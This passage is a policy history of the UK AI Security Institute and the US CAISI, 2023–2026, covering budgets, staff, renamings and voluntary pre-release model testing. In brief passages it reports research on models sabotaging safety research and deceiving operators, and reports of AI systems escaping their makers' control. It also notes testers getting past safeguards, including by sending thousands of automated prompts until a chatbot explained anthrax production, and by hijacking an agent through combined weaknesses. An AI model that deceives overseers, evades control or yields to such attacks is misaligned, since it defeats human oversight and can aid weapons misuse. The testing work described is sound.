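AISI ran these tests with Inspect, a software library its engineers had written for testing AI models. In May 2024 it released Inspect free for anyone to use or modify. By November some of the leading AI developers and other governments were using it, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, and AISI was adding dozens of ready-made tests. A shared tool makes it easier for one team to repeat another's test and check the result. Because these developers were now using software written by the people who tested them,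 AISI had some influence that did not depend on access to their unreleased models.

AISI also announced an office in San Francisco that May. It said in its fourth progress report that the office would help it work closely with the American government and recruit people who did not want to move to London. Most of the leading AI companies were also in or near the city.

The team had grown from 23 technical researchers in February to more than 30. Its members' combined experience of frontier AI had risen much more slowly after the summit, from 150 years to 168 by January. Two early recruits, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, had left by February to return to other work.

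### Joint tests with the Americans

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together on testing. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. The first published result of the partnership was a test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The two institutes published their technical report in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

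Calling the tests "joint" slightly overstated the collaboration. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and, for biology, published only the American results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed the testing and added that METR, an independent testing group, had also assessed the model.

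The institutes found the new Claude was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards, but Anthropic released the model anyway. In December the institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which they had also carried out before its release.

By then AISI had pre-release access to models from all three companies whose chiefs had met Sunak in May 2023. Two of those companies had also dealt directly with the US government, and perhaps found it easier to give AISI access at the same time. AISI did not depend entirely on American help, since it had tested Gemini Ultra and the June version of Claude before August.

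### What voluntary tests could settle

Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung counted 16 models tested in AISI's first year. Without a list, outsiders could not tell how many were thorough tests of unreleased models and how many were quick checks of models already on sale. TIME could confirm three models tested before release: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests were not "government safety certificates". Irving told TIME that the science of testing was not yet strong enough to rule out all the risks, and that greater confidence would take far more resources.

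AISI kept many of its findings secret and often did not disclose whether a company had acted on them, citing security and the companies' intellectual property. Security is a good reason in some cases, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. But it doesn't explain why ministers could not say which models AISI had tested or whether a developer had fixed a problem. Without this information, outsiders could not judge whether the tests had made any model safer. The government was still withholding such details in January 2026, when an MP asked which companies besides Google DeepMind had given access to their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

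In February 2024 the companies had asked what would happen if AISI found a serious flaw, and by the end of the year there was still no firm answer. At the Seoul summit in May, 16 companies had promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. Yoshua Bengio called this an important step but said it would need regulation behind it. AISI was working on its own list of abilities that should trigger stricter rules. Until a government adopted such rules, the companies would decide what to do about AISI's findings. Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

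By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, Narayan told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By July 2026 it was receiving recent frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Access had also become deeper, though unevenly. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research, Anthropic let them read its models' full written reasoning, but they lacked that access for OpenAI's GPT-5.

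The law had not changed by February 2026, when a member of the House of Lords put it to Narayan that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. Narayan compared AI to the internet instead and pointed to AISI's work with developers before release (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Companies could still refuse that work, and Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

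## July 2024 to December 2025: Britain's institute after Sunak

Rishi Sunak lost the general election of 4 July 2024, eight months after he founded AISI. Keir Starmer became prime minister and Peter Kyle took charge of DSIT. AISI had lost its main sponsor and no law protected it, so its capacity should have started to shrink if it had depended on Sunak.

AISI instead grew from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, six weeks before the vote. DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. "Technical researchers" and "technical staff" may not cover exactly the same jobs, but that would hardly account for a threefold rise.

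| | Under Sunak | Under Starmer, to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million for the Taskforce, then a promise of yearly funding with no amount attached | £66 million for 2025/26, with £60 million a year planned after that |
| Technical staff | More than 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 by March 2026 |
| Models tested | Five in the results of May 2024 | 16 by November 2024, more than 30 by October 2025 |
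| Subjects | Misuse, harm to society (including bias), safeguards, loss of control | Misuse, with more work on crime; safeguards; loss of control; no focus on bias |
| Legal powers | None | None, though Labour had promised a law |

The 16 models include some that AISI tested while Sunak was still in office, because Ilott and Leung counted tests over the year to November 2024. AISI tested about 15 more in the following eleven months, so its pace hardly changed even though its staff multiplied. Perhaps each test took more work as models improved, or perhaps many of the new staff went into research, but the totals don't show which.

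### The cancelled computers

In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced less than a year earlier, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh University, a machine able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million would have expanded the AI Research Resource, the shared public computing to which AISI has priority access.

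None of the money was AISI's, and Labour denied that it was cutting anything. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reports DSIT's explanation that the Conservatives had never put new money for the projects into their spending plans. That November, Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh computer "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

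The government kept the £300 million it had already committed to the AI Research Resource, and Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, opened in July 2025. AISI therefore lost the prospect of more computing power but kept the machines it was using.

The prospect returned ten months later, in June 2025, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that she also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource.

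### AISI's own budget

DSIT gave AISI £66 million for the financial year from April 2025 and called it "continued investment" (DSIT, 2025). Sunak's government had promised to keep AISI's funding at the previous year's level. There seems to be no published figure for that year, so nobody outside government can check whether Labour kept the promise in full.

The £66 million probably wasn't a disguised cut, since a unit whose budget is being cut does not usually keep hiring, as AISI did. DSIT could also afford the sum. Kyle told MPs in autumn 2024 that the Budget had raised his department's research spending by 8.5% after inflation, according to UK Parliament.

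Reeves announced £240 million for AISI in June 2025, and DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* repeated the figure that October. But the sum covers four years, which comes to £60 million a year, 9% less than AISI received in 2025/26.

In the spending plan published the same day, DSIT (2025) said in a footnote that the money was meant to "maintain current operations". Seven of the plan's nine budget lines rise in April 2026. The two that fall are AISI's and Britain's payment towards European Union programmes, which drops partly because an older scheme was winding down. ARIA's budget would go from £184 million to £400 million by 2029/30, while AISI's would stay at £60 million throughout. If prices rose by 2% a year, AISI would end the decade with about 16% less to spend, in real terms, than it had in 2025/26.

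Judging by the published figures, Labour did not cut AISI's budget in 2024 or 2025, but in October 2025 it planned a modest cut from April 2026. It may not have made the cut. In November 2026 AISI's website still listed its funding as £66 million a year, although the page may have been out of date.

### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The institute kept the initials AISI.

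In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not looking into freedom of speech. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

That was not true of AISI's original remit, in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had included bias. His claim was closer to the truth about AISI's work, since the May 2024 results did not cover bias.

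In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and DSIT's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. These are useful, but neither is a team of scientists with access to unreleased frontier models. The government had become less likely to find out before a new model's release that it would treat people unfairly.

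The additions were mostly about crime. AISI set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team's work included fraud, images of child sexual abuse and, according to DSIT's *Performance report* (2025), counter-terrorism. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on scientific abilities with both peaceful and military uses. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, whose weights anyone can download. He had just mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier. AISI would share the test results with Britain's allies but not publish them.

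Most of the old programme stayed, including its concern with losing control of advanced AI, which Kyle said "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the renaming, he promised that AISI's work "won't change". Less than three weeks later, according to the government, AISI opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers.

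AISI also kept some of its research on society. It still lists work on whether AI could manipulate people's views and on how to make society more resilient as AI spreads.

### Retreat, signal or protection

Many people saw a retreat. *Fortune* ran the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), and *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a later article on Opinio Juris, describes British policy as having taken a "sharp turn". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It saw this as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and intelligence, where the models' own vulnerability to cyber-attack could endanger national security.

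The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, which gave critics another reason to worry. The two sides would explore using Anthropic's models in public services, and a separate unit of DSIT would manage the work. DSIT was now seeking Anthropic as a supplier and economic partner while its own testers looked for faults in the company's models. A month earlier, TIME had pointed out that Labour had good reason not to antagonise AI companies, because it hoped they would help a weak economy.

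AISI dropped its work on bias but kept its work on weapons and loss of control, so it is hard to call the renaming a retreat from catastrophic risk. By dropping bias, Labour made official the imbalance between future risks and present harms that critics of the Bletchley summit had complained about. However, AISI began to do more about fraud and child abuse images, which are also present harms.

The second interpretation is that Kyle was addressing the US government. Donald Trump had returned to office in January. In the week of the Munich speech, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported the British renaming alongside his remark. Britain, like the United States, had also declined to sign the summit's declaration.

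Kyle's choice of words supports this. Few people in Britain thought AISI was policing speech, but American conservatives often accused technology companies and officials of doing so in the name of safety. Kyle also praised American companies for taking security seriously and promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He officially justified the new name by saying it fitted what the public expected of such a body, but gave no evidence for this claim.

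AISI had plenty to lose in Washington. The companies it tests are mostly American, and its closest foreign partner was the American institute. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes an expert who called that partnership "very robust" and traced it to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links the two countries with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The circumstantial case for a signal is therefore good, although no British minister has admitted to sending one. (The American institute changed its own name in June 2025, so Britain was not copying it.)

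The renaming may also have protected AISI. "Safety" had become a partisan word, while few politicians of any party want to cut spending on security. Under the new name, researchers could keep studying whether models deceive their operators, and a minister who said he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" could fund the work. There is no record that Kyle or Hogarth planned this. Hogarth said publicly that AISI had focused on security "from the start".

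This explanation fits the later evidence better than retreat, since AISI kept its budget that year and continued hiring. It is also consistent with the name being a signal, because a name that pleased Washington would help protect an institute that needed access to American models.

### The promised law

Labour had promised to do more for AISI than Sunak did. Its 2024 manifesto committed it to binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would have made it harder to close and could have obliged companies to let it test their models. AISI's leaders evidently wanted this, as Ilott and Leung in November 2024 called the plan "a critical step" towards the power and independence that AISI needed.

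Ministers became less definite about legislation between October 2024 and March 2025. In October the minister Feryal Clark repeated both promises in a written answer, according to Parallel Parliament. In January she was still promising "binding requirements" and told an MP that the law would put AISI on a permanent footing (Parallel Parliament). By the end of March, after the renaming, the government said only that it was "clear in its ambition" to legislate (Parallel Parliament).

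In July another MP asked Clark whether AISI would get statutory powers. She replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that regulators should deal with most systems "at the point of use", but did not mention a bill (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

Regulating AI at the point of use means that the medical regulator checks a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator checks a system that approves loans. This works reasonably well when the danger comes from a particular product, but badly for a model that can help anyone write malicious software, because no hospital or bank is responsible for that use and the model is already on sale by the time a regulator notices. Clark and Lloyd both referred to "most" AI systems, which left room for separate rules on frontier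 models, but the government had not introduced any by the end of 2025.

So under Labour AISI became bigger without becoming more powerful.

### Why it survived

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the American political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the agencies the United States created between 1946 and 1997 had already gone. Herbert Kaufman had suggested in the 1970s that government agencies were close to immortal. Lewis found that a change in who held political power was one of the main causes of termination. In later work, he found that agencies last longer when their founders insulate them from the president, for example with a board whose members serve fixed terms.

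By these standards AISI was very vulnerable in July 2024. It was eight months old and part of a ministry, and another party had just taken power. It had so little protection that Kyle could later change its name in a speech.

A change of party endangers an agency mainly when the new party dislikes it, and Labour never disliked AISI. In opposition, Kyle had complained that Sunak was doing too little about AI, and Labour's manifesto went further than anything Sunak had proposed. AISI survived the loss of its founder, but the election did not test whether it could survive a hostile government.

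Sunak's funding promise can't have done much to save AISI. His government had promised the £1.3 billion of computing in the same few months, and Labour cancelled that within weeks of taking office and could have done the same to AISI.

The difference in cost is a better explanation. AISI's £66 million was about 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget, and a twentieth of what the government saved, at least on paper, by shelving the computers. Closing AISI would have saved very little and embarrassed Britain abroad. But its low cost offered only partial protection, because small budgets are also easy to trim, and in October 2025 DSIT planned to trim AISI's.

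AISI also had ties to the security services. Its advisory board in May 2024 included the director of GCHQ and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. After the renaming, AISI had joint projects with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and it drew on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. An official who wanted to cut AISI would have had to explain the decision to all of these officials and bodies. This is a plausible reason for AISI's survival, because Britain's intelligence agencies are old and influential. There is no public evidence that any of these officials or bodies ever had to defend AISI.

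AISI also kept Hogarth, Leung, Nate Burnikell and Chris Summerfield, who all joined before the election and still had senior roles in late 2026. Without them, AISI could have kept its budget and still lost much of its ability to test models, because experienced testers are harder to replace than funding. But their staying was partly a result of AISI's survival, since good people tend to stay where the work is secure and interesting.

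Some of the same people still had influence with the prime minister. Matt Clifford, Sunak's former adviser, wrote Labour's main AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Later that year Starmer chose Leung as his own AI adviser, which gave AISI the kind of direct access to No 10 it had under Sunak. Her appointment appears to have come after Reeves settled the budget in June, so it explains AISI's standing in government better than it explains its funding.

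Starmer himself was a much less active sponsor. He held no summit like Bletchley, and his government talked about AI mainly as a source of growth. His case suggests that a leader has to do far more to create a testing body than to keep one, since Sunak had to find the money, give up a senior official and press reluctant colleagues, while Starmer mostly had to leave AISI alone.

Fear of catastrophe explains even less of this period. Politicians talked about catastrophic risk less in 2025 than in 2023, and Kyle deliberately sounded optimistic. If support for AISI had depended on alarm, it should have been falling by then.

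In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of tests on more than 30 models. The models completed about a tenth of the hacking tasks that AISI considered suitable for an apprentice in early 2024, and about half in 2025. AISI's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, although the best-protected models now took them hours instead of minutes. To measure these changes, AISI had to keep its tests and the people who understood them through an election, a new name and two technology secretaries. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle when he moved to another ministry in September 2025, kept AISI going.

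## November 2023 to 2026: the American institute's small budget, cuts and renaming

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute. A year later the institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. If structural factors decide who can test frontier AI, it should soon have become the world's leading institute, because OpenAI and Anthropic were American, Google DeepMind had an American owner, and America had more AI researchers and much larger intelligence agencies than Britain.

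### Why the richer country started with less

Harris was carrying out a plan that President Biden had begun two days earlier with an executive order on AI. Such an order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Biden went further than Sunak in one respect, using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But a president can't use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not provided, and the next president can revoke it.

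The Commerce Department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. This was sensible, because testing AI is partly a measurement problem and NIST does not regulate the companies that work with it. In ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a coalition that included universities, campaigners and a software industry association called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards.

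NIST was also short of money. In March 2024, four months after Harris announced the new institute, Congress passed a spending law that cut NIST's overall budget by about a tenth and allowed up to $10 million for the institute. That month the *Washington Post* reported mould and power cuts in NIST's laboratories.

NIST then asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). Congress extended the 2024 funding arrangements until September 2025 instead of passing an ordinary budget for the following year, so the institute missed its best chance to grow.

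The 2026 spending law gave NIST's research account $1.25 billion, according to the explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, but $405 million of this was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. Two-thirds of the $386 million for construction was also for outside projects. That left $128 million for NIST's own repairs, and Congress asked for quarterly reports on the maintenance backlog. Congress allowed the AI institute "up to" $10 million, with no minimum, compared with about forty times as much for the outside research projects.

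Sunak had a Commons majority, while Biden faced a House of Representatives controlled by the other party. This explains much of the difference in money, though perhaps not all of it, because Biden's government does not seem to have asked for a testing body on the British scale. Even the whole $47.7 million, had Congress granted it, was meant for all of NIST's AI work and was less than half of Sunak's initial £100 million.

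### Agreements and tests under Biden

The institute did well with what it had. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. Paul Christiano, who had been on the British Taskforce's advisory board, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, so the two governments were recruiting from the same small group.

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like Britain's arrangements, but they were formal documents. Being American probably helped the institute, because the companies had more reason to stay on good terms with a government that could regulate them at home. That autumn the institute and AISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

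On 24 October, Biden issued a national security memorandum that gave the institute a larger role. It became the government's main contact with companies for voluntary testing, and Biden told it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. It would test whether the models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would do classified work on cyber threats, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks.

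This division of work makes the comparison with Britain harder, because the United States could spend more on testing AI than the institute's $10 million. The NSA and the nuclear laboratories already had staff, computers and classified information, which a small office at NIST did not need to replicate. But nobody outside the government can tell how many frontier models these agencies tested, or how well. The institute was the part of the system that companies and other governments could see.

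Donald Trump won the presidential election twelve days after Biden signed the memorandum.

### Repeal, dismissals and a new name

Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had led to the institute's creation on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the requirement to report safety tests but did not close the institute, which was part of the Commerce Department and had money from Congress.

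Kelly left in early February. A few days later Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the Paris AI summit, the main international meeting on AI. The government sent nobody from the institute, which had hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco the previous November.

In February, the press reported that as many as 500 jobs at NIST were at risk, and some people expected the institute to lose most of its staff. In early March, NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits and have less protection than other civil servants. Many of them worked in the office that was distributing subsidies to semiconductor manufacturers.

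There seems to be no published count of how many of the people dismissed worked at the institute. It had only about a dozen staff the previous October, so they can have been only a minority of those dismissed, unless it had hired very quickly over the winter. It was also barely a year old, so many of its staff were recent recruits and easy to dismiss. No good figure therefore supports the claim that Trump's cuts emptied the institute. It certainly lost its director, and its staff had to work for months without knowing who would be next.

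On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Britain's AISI had dropped the word "safety" from its name four months earlier, but Peter Kyle had kept loss of control among the subjects it studied. Lutnick emphasised cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, which he called demonstrable risks. He also gave CAISI the new jobs of looking for dangers in foreign models and defending American companies against what he considered unnecessary regulation abroad.

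The second job was strange for a testing body, because an office that promotes American models overseas has a reason to keep quiet about the faults it finds in them.

CAISI went on testing, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. By combining them with another attack, CAISI's testers could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This finding and the fix are better evidence of useful testing than any of the announcements.

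CAISI also tested DeepSeek's models and published the results that autumn. It concluded that they were behind the best American models and much easier to misuse. This work won it support from Republicans. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd praised its "leading role" in comparing Chinese and American models for the public.

The administration had proposed cuts at NIST, but in January 2026 Congress increased the agency's funding and again allowed CAISI up to $10 million. Congress's control over spending, which had kept Biden from enlarging the institute quickly, now made it harder for Trump to shrink it.

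### April to June 2026: new interest and a struggle for control

The White House became much more interested in testing in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Trump's officials had treated safety testing as something that slowed innovation, but this model might help an enemy break into American computer systems.

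The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who ran the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports this invitation, citing The Information, a technology news site.

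On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as part of a sharp change in the White House's approach. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan, according to Executive Gov (2026).

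The same announcement contained the best evidence of CAISI's capacity. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is deeper access than AISI appears to have had to Claude in June 2024. The figure can't be compared directly with the 30 models AISI had tested by October 2025, because CAISI may have tested the same model several times, but it is still a lot of work for an office with $10 million a year.

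The Commerce Department then took down the part of its website that described the new agreements and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation. This did not itself cancel the agreements, but it was odd because they were a recent success.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI that gave tasks to the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and others. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

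A pause on all reports hides even the harmless ones, though security can justify some secrecy and AISI also withholds many of its findings. Budd made this objection in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, which Senator Budd's office (2026) published on 30 June. He asked for CAISI to resume publishing, and argued that understanding frontier AI would become more important as more industries used it. He objected even though he belonged to the president's party and supported its goal of beating China.

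The government was also making decisions about models faster than it was building the means to assess them. In the second week of June it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the ban chaotic and argued that the administration's cuts to federal agencies had undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. Britain could not have imposed such a ban on an American company's customers around the world. The United States had more power over the companies, but it needed good testers to know when to use it.

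### What Congress offered

CAISI had plenty of support in Congress, but this had not yet brought it more money. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law, which would make it much harder for a president or commerce secretary to close the center. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

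When Congress authorises money, it permits a programme to receive a certain amount, but a separate spending law has to provide the cash. So CAISI could still receive $10 million even if the bill passed.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he accepted that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts it could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman promised to work on the amount but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

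In July Obernolte and a bipartisan group proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest frontier developers, with lighter rules for smaller ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would also require assessments of catastrophic risk. The audits would require companies to let outsiders examine their models, which neither the American nor the British government could require in 2026. But the auditors would not necessarily work for the government, so the Act could improve oversight without making CAISI bigger.

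### The "Super Intelligence Force"

Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall was the second director CAISI had lost since April.

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to agree to a voluntary safety pact with "tremendous self-policing". CAISI was the obvious candidate to check whether they kept to it. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026).

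On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a body that would coordinate federal policy and deal with industry and the public. Coordination may be useful when several agencies want to review the same models, but it is a different job from testing them.

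Trump had also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST retitled its main AI web page *Super intelligence*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

A week after the force was announced, Reuters reported a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts depend on anonymous sources, but both describe the White House taking closer control.

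People outside government disagreed about whether this was good for CAISI. Critics feared that political staff would soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The British case partly supports the second view, because the Taskforce benefited from reporting to Sunak. But Sunak let Ollie Ilott, a senior official in his own office, leave to run the Taskforce, whereas the White House planned to take officials from CAISI, which was already very small and had no permanent head.

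### Capacity or announcements?

| | End of 2024 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 million a year | Up to $10 million a year |
| Staff | About a dozen in October | No published total; departures, and an acting director |
| Access | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well |
| Tests | Two joint tests with AISI published | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 |
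| Publication | Reports on named models | No reports on models since the pause in June |

CAISI gained most in access to models. By May 2026 it had agreements with five of the leading American developers, counting Google DeepMind with its American parent, and at least some of them were giving it models without the usual safeguards. The renewed attention probably helped with the last three agreements, since they came within weeks of Mythos. It can't explain most of the 40 evaluations, because CAISI must have done many of them before April.

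CAISI's budget did not grow, although prices had risen since 2024. The Associated Press put it at about one-eighth of AISI's. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, so opposition from the leading companies does not seem to explain why it stayed small.

CAISI was still working in the autumn. On 28 October Scale, an American AI company, published DualChem, a set of tests to help government agencies judge the risk that a model poses in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. Working with a company is a sensible way to stretch a small budget, but it does not replace CAISI's own reports, from which outsiders had learned how particular models performed.

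The NSA may have secretly built a good testing team under the June order, which would mean the United States has gained more capacity than CAISI's figures show, but there is no public evidence either way. Based on what is public, Trump's attention in 2026 produced better access and many announcements, but no larger budget, no settled leadership and less published work. Unlike Sunak with the Taskforce, he did not find money for CAISI and then protect it from the rest of the government.

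Congress could still change CAISI's budget. Lawmakers had not agreed on spending for fiscal year 2027, and a temporary spending law was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). The Senate's bills kept most civilian research budgets close to their 2026 levels. If lawmakers treat CAISI the same way, it will get about $10 million again.

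## 2026: the institute's warnings and a second prime minister's attention

AISI, the testing institute that grew out of Rishi Sunak's interest in AI in 2023, may have helped to interest Andy Burnham in the subject in 2026. On 30 November Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, read parts of a letter from AISI to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. That spring AISI had tested Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that also revived the White House's interest in testing.

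### The Mythos test

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to test it. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

AISI's cyber tests that spring included a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. A long attack is harder than a series of separate puzzles because a model that can manage every step may still lose track of its plan. In May 2024, no model had finished any of AISI's long software tasks. Those tasks were different, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but the models had clearly improved a great deal in two years.

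This does not prove that a model could break into a bank whose security staff are watching for intruders. The success rate matters too, because an attacker who needs fifty attempts is more likely to set off an alarm.

AISI was also still getting past the models' safeguards. A team led by Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. When another chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, the team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it answered.

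AISI could publish its Mythos results six days after Anthropic's announcement largely because it already had the staff and the tests. But it had no legal right to access Mythos, and AI companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models.

The Mythos test should have made a prime minister care about AI, if AISI's findings alone could do so. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and Keir Starmer's AI adviser, so the results could reach him easily. But Starmer's successor, who took office three months later, had other priorities.

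### Burnham's first months

Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, said he would focus on the cost of living, more power for the regions, and social care. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, noted that few of these seemed to involve technology, whereas Starmer had hoped AI would bring growth. Burnham also scrapped the government's digital identity scheme and spread responsibility for technology policy across Whitehall.

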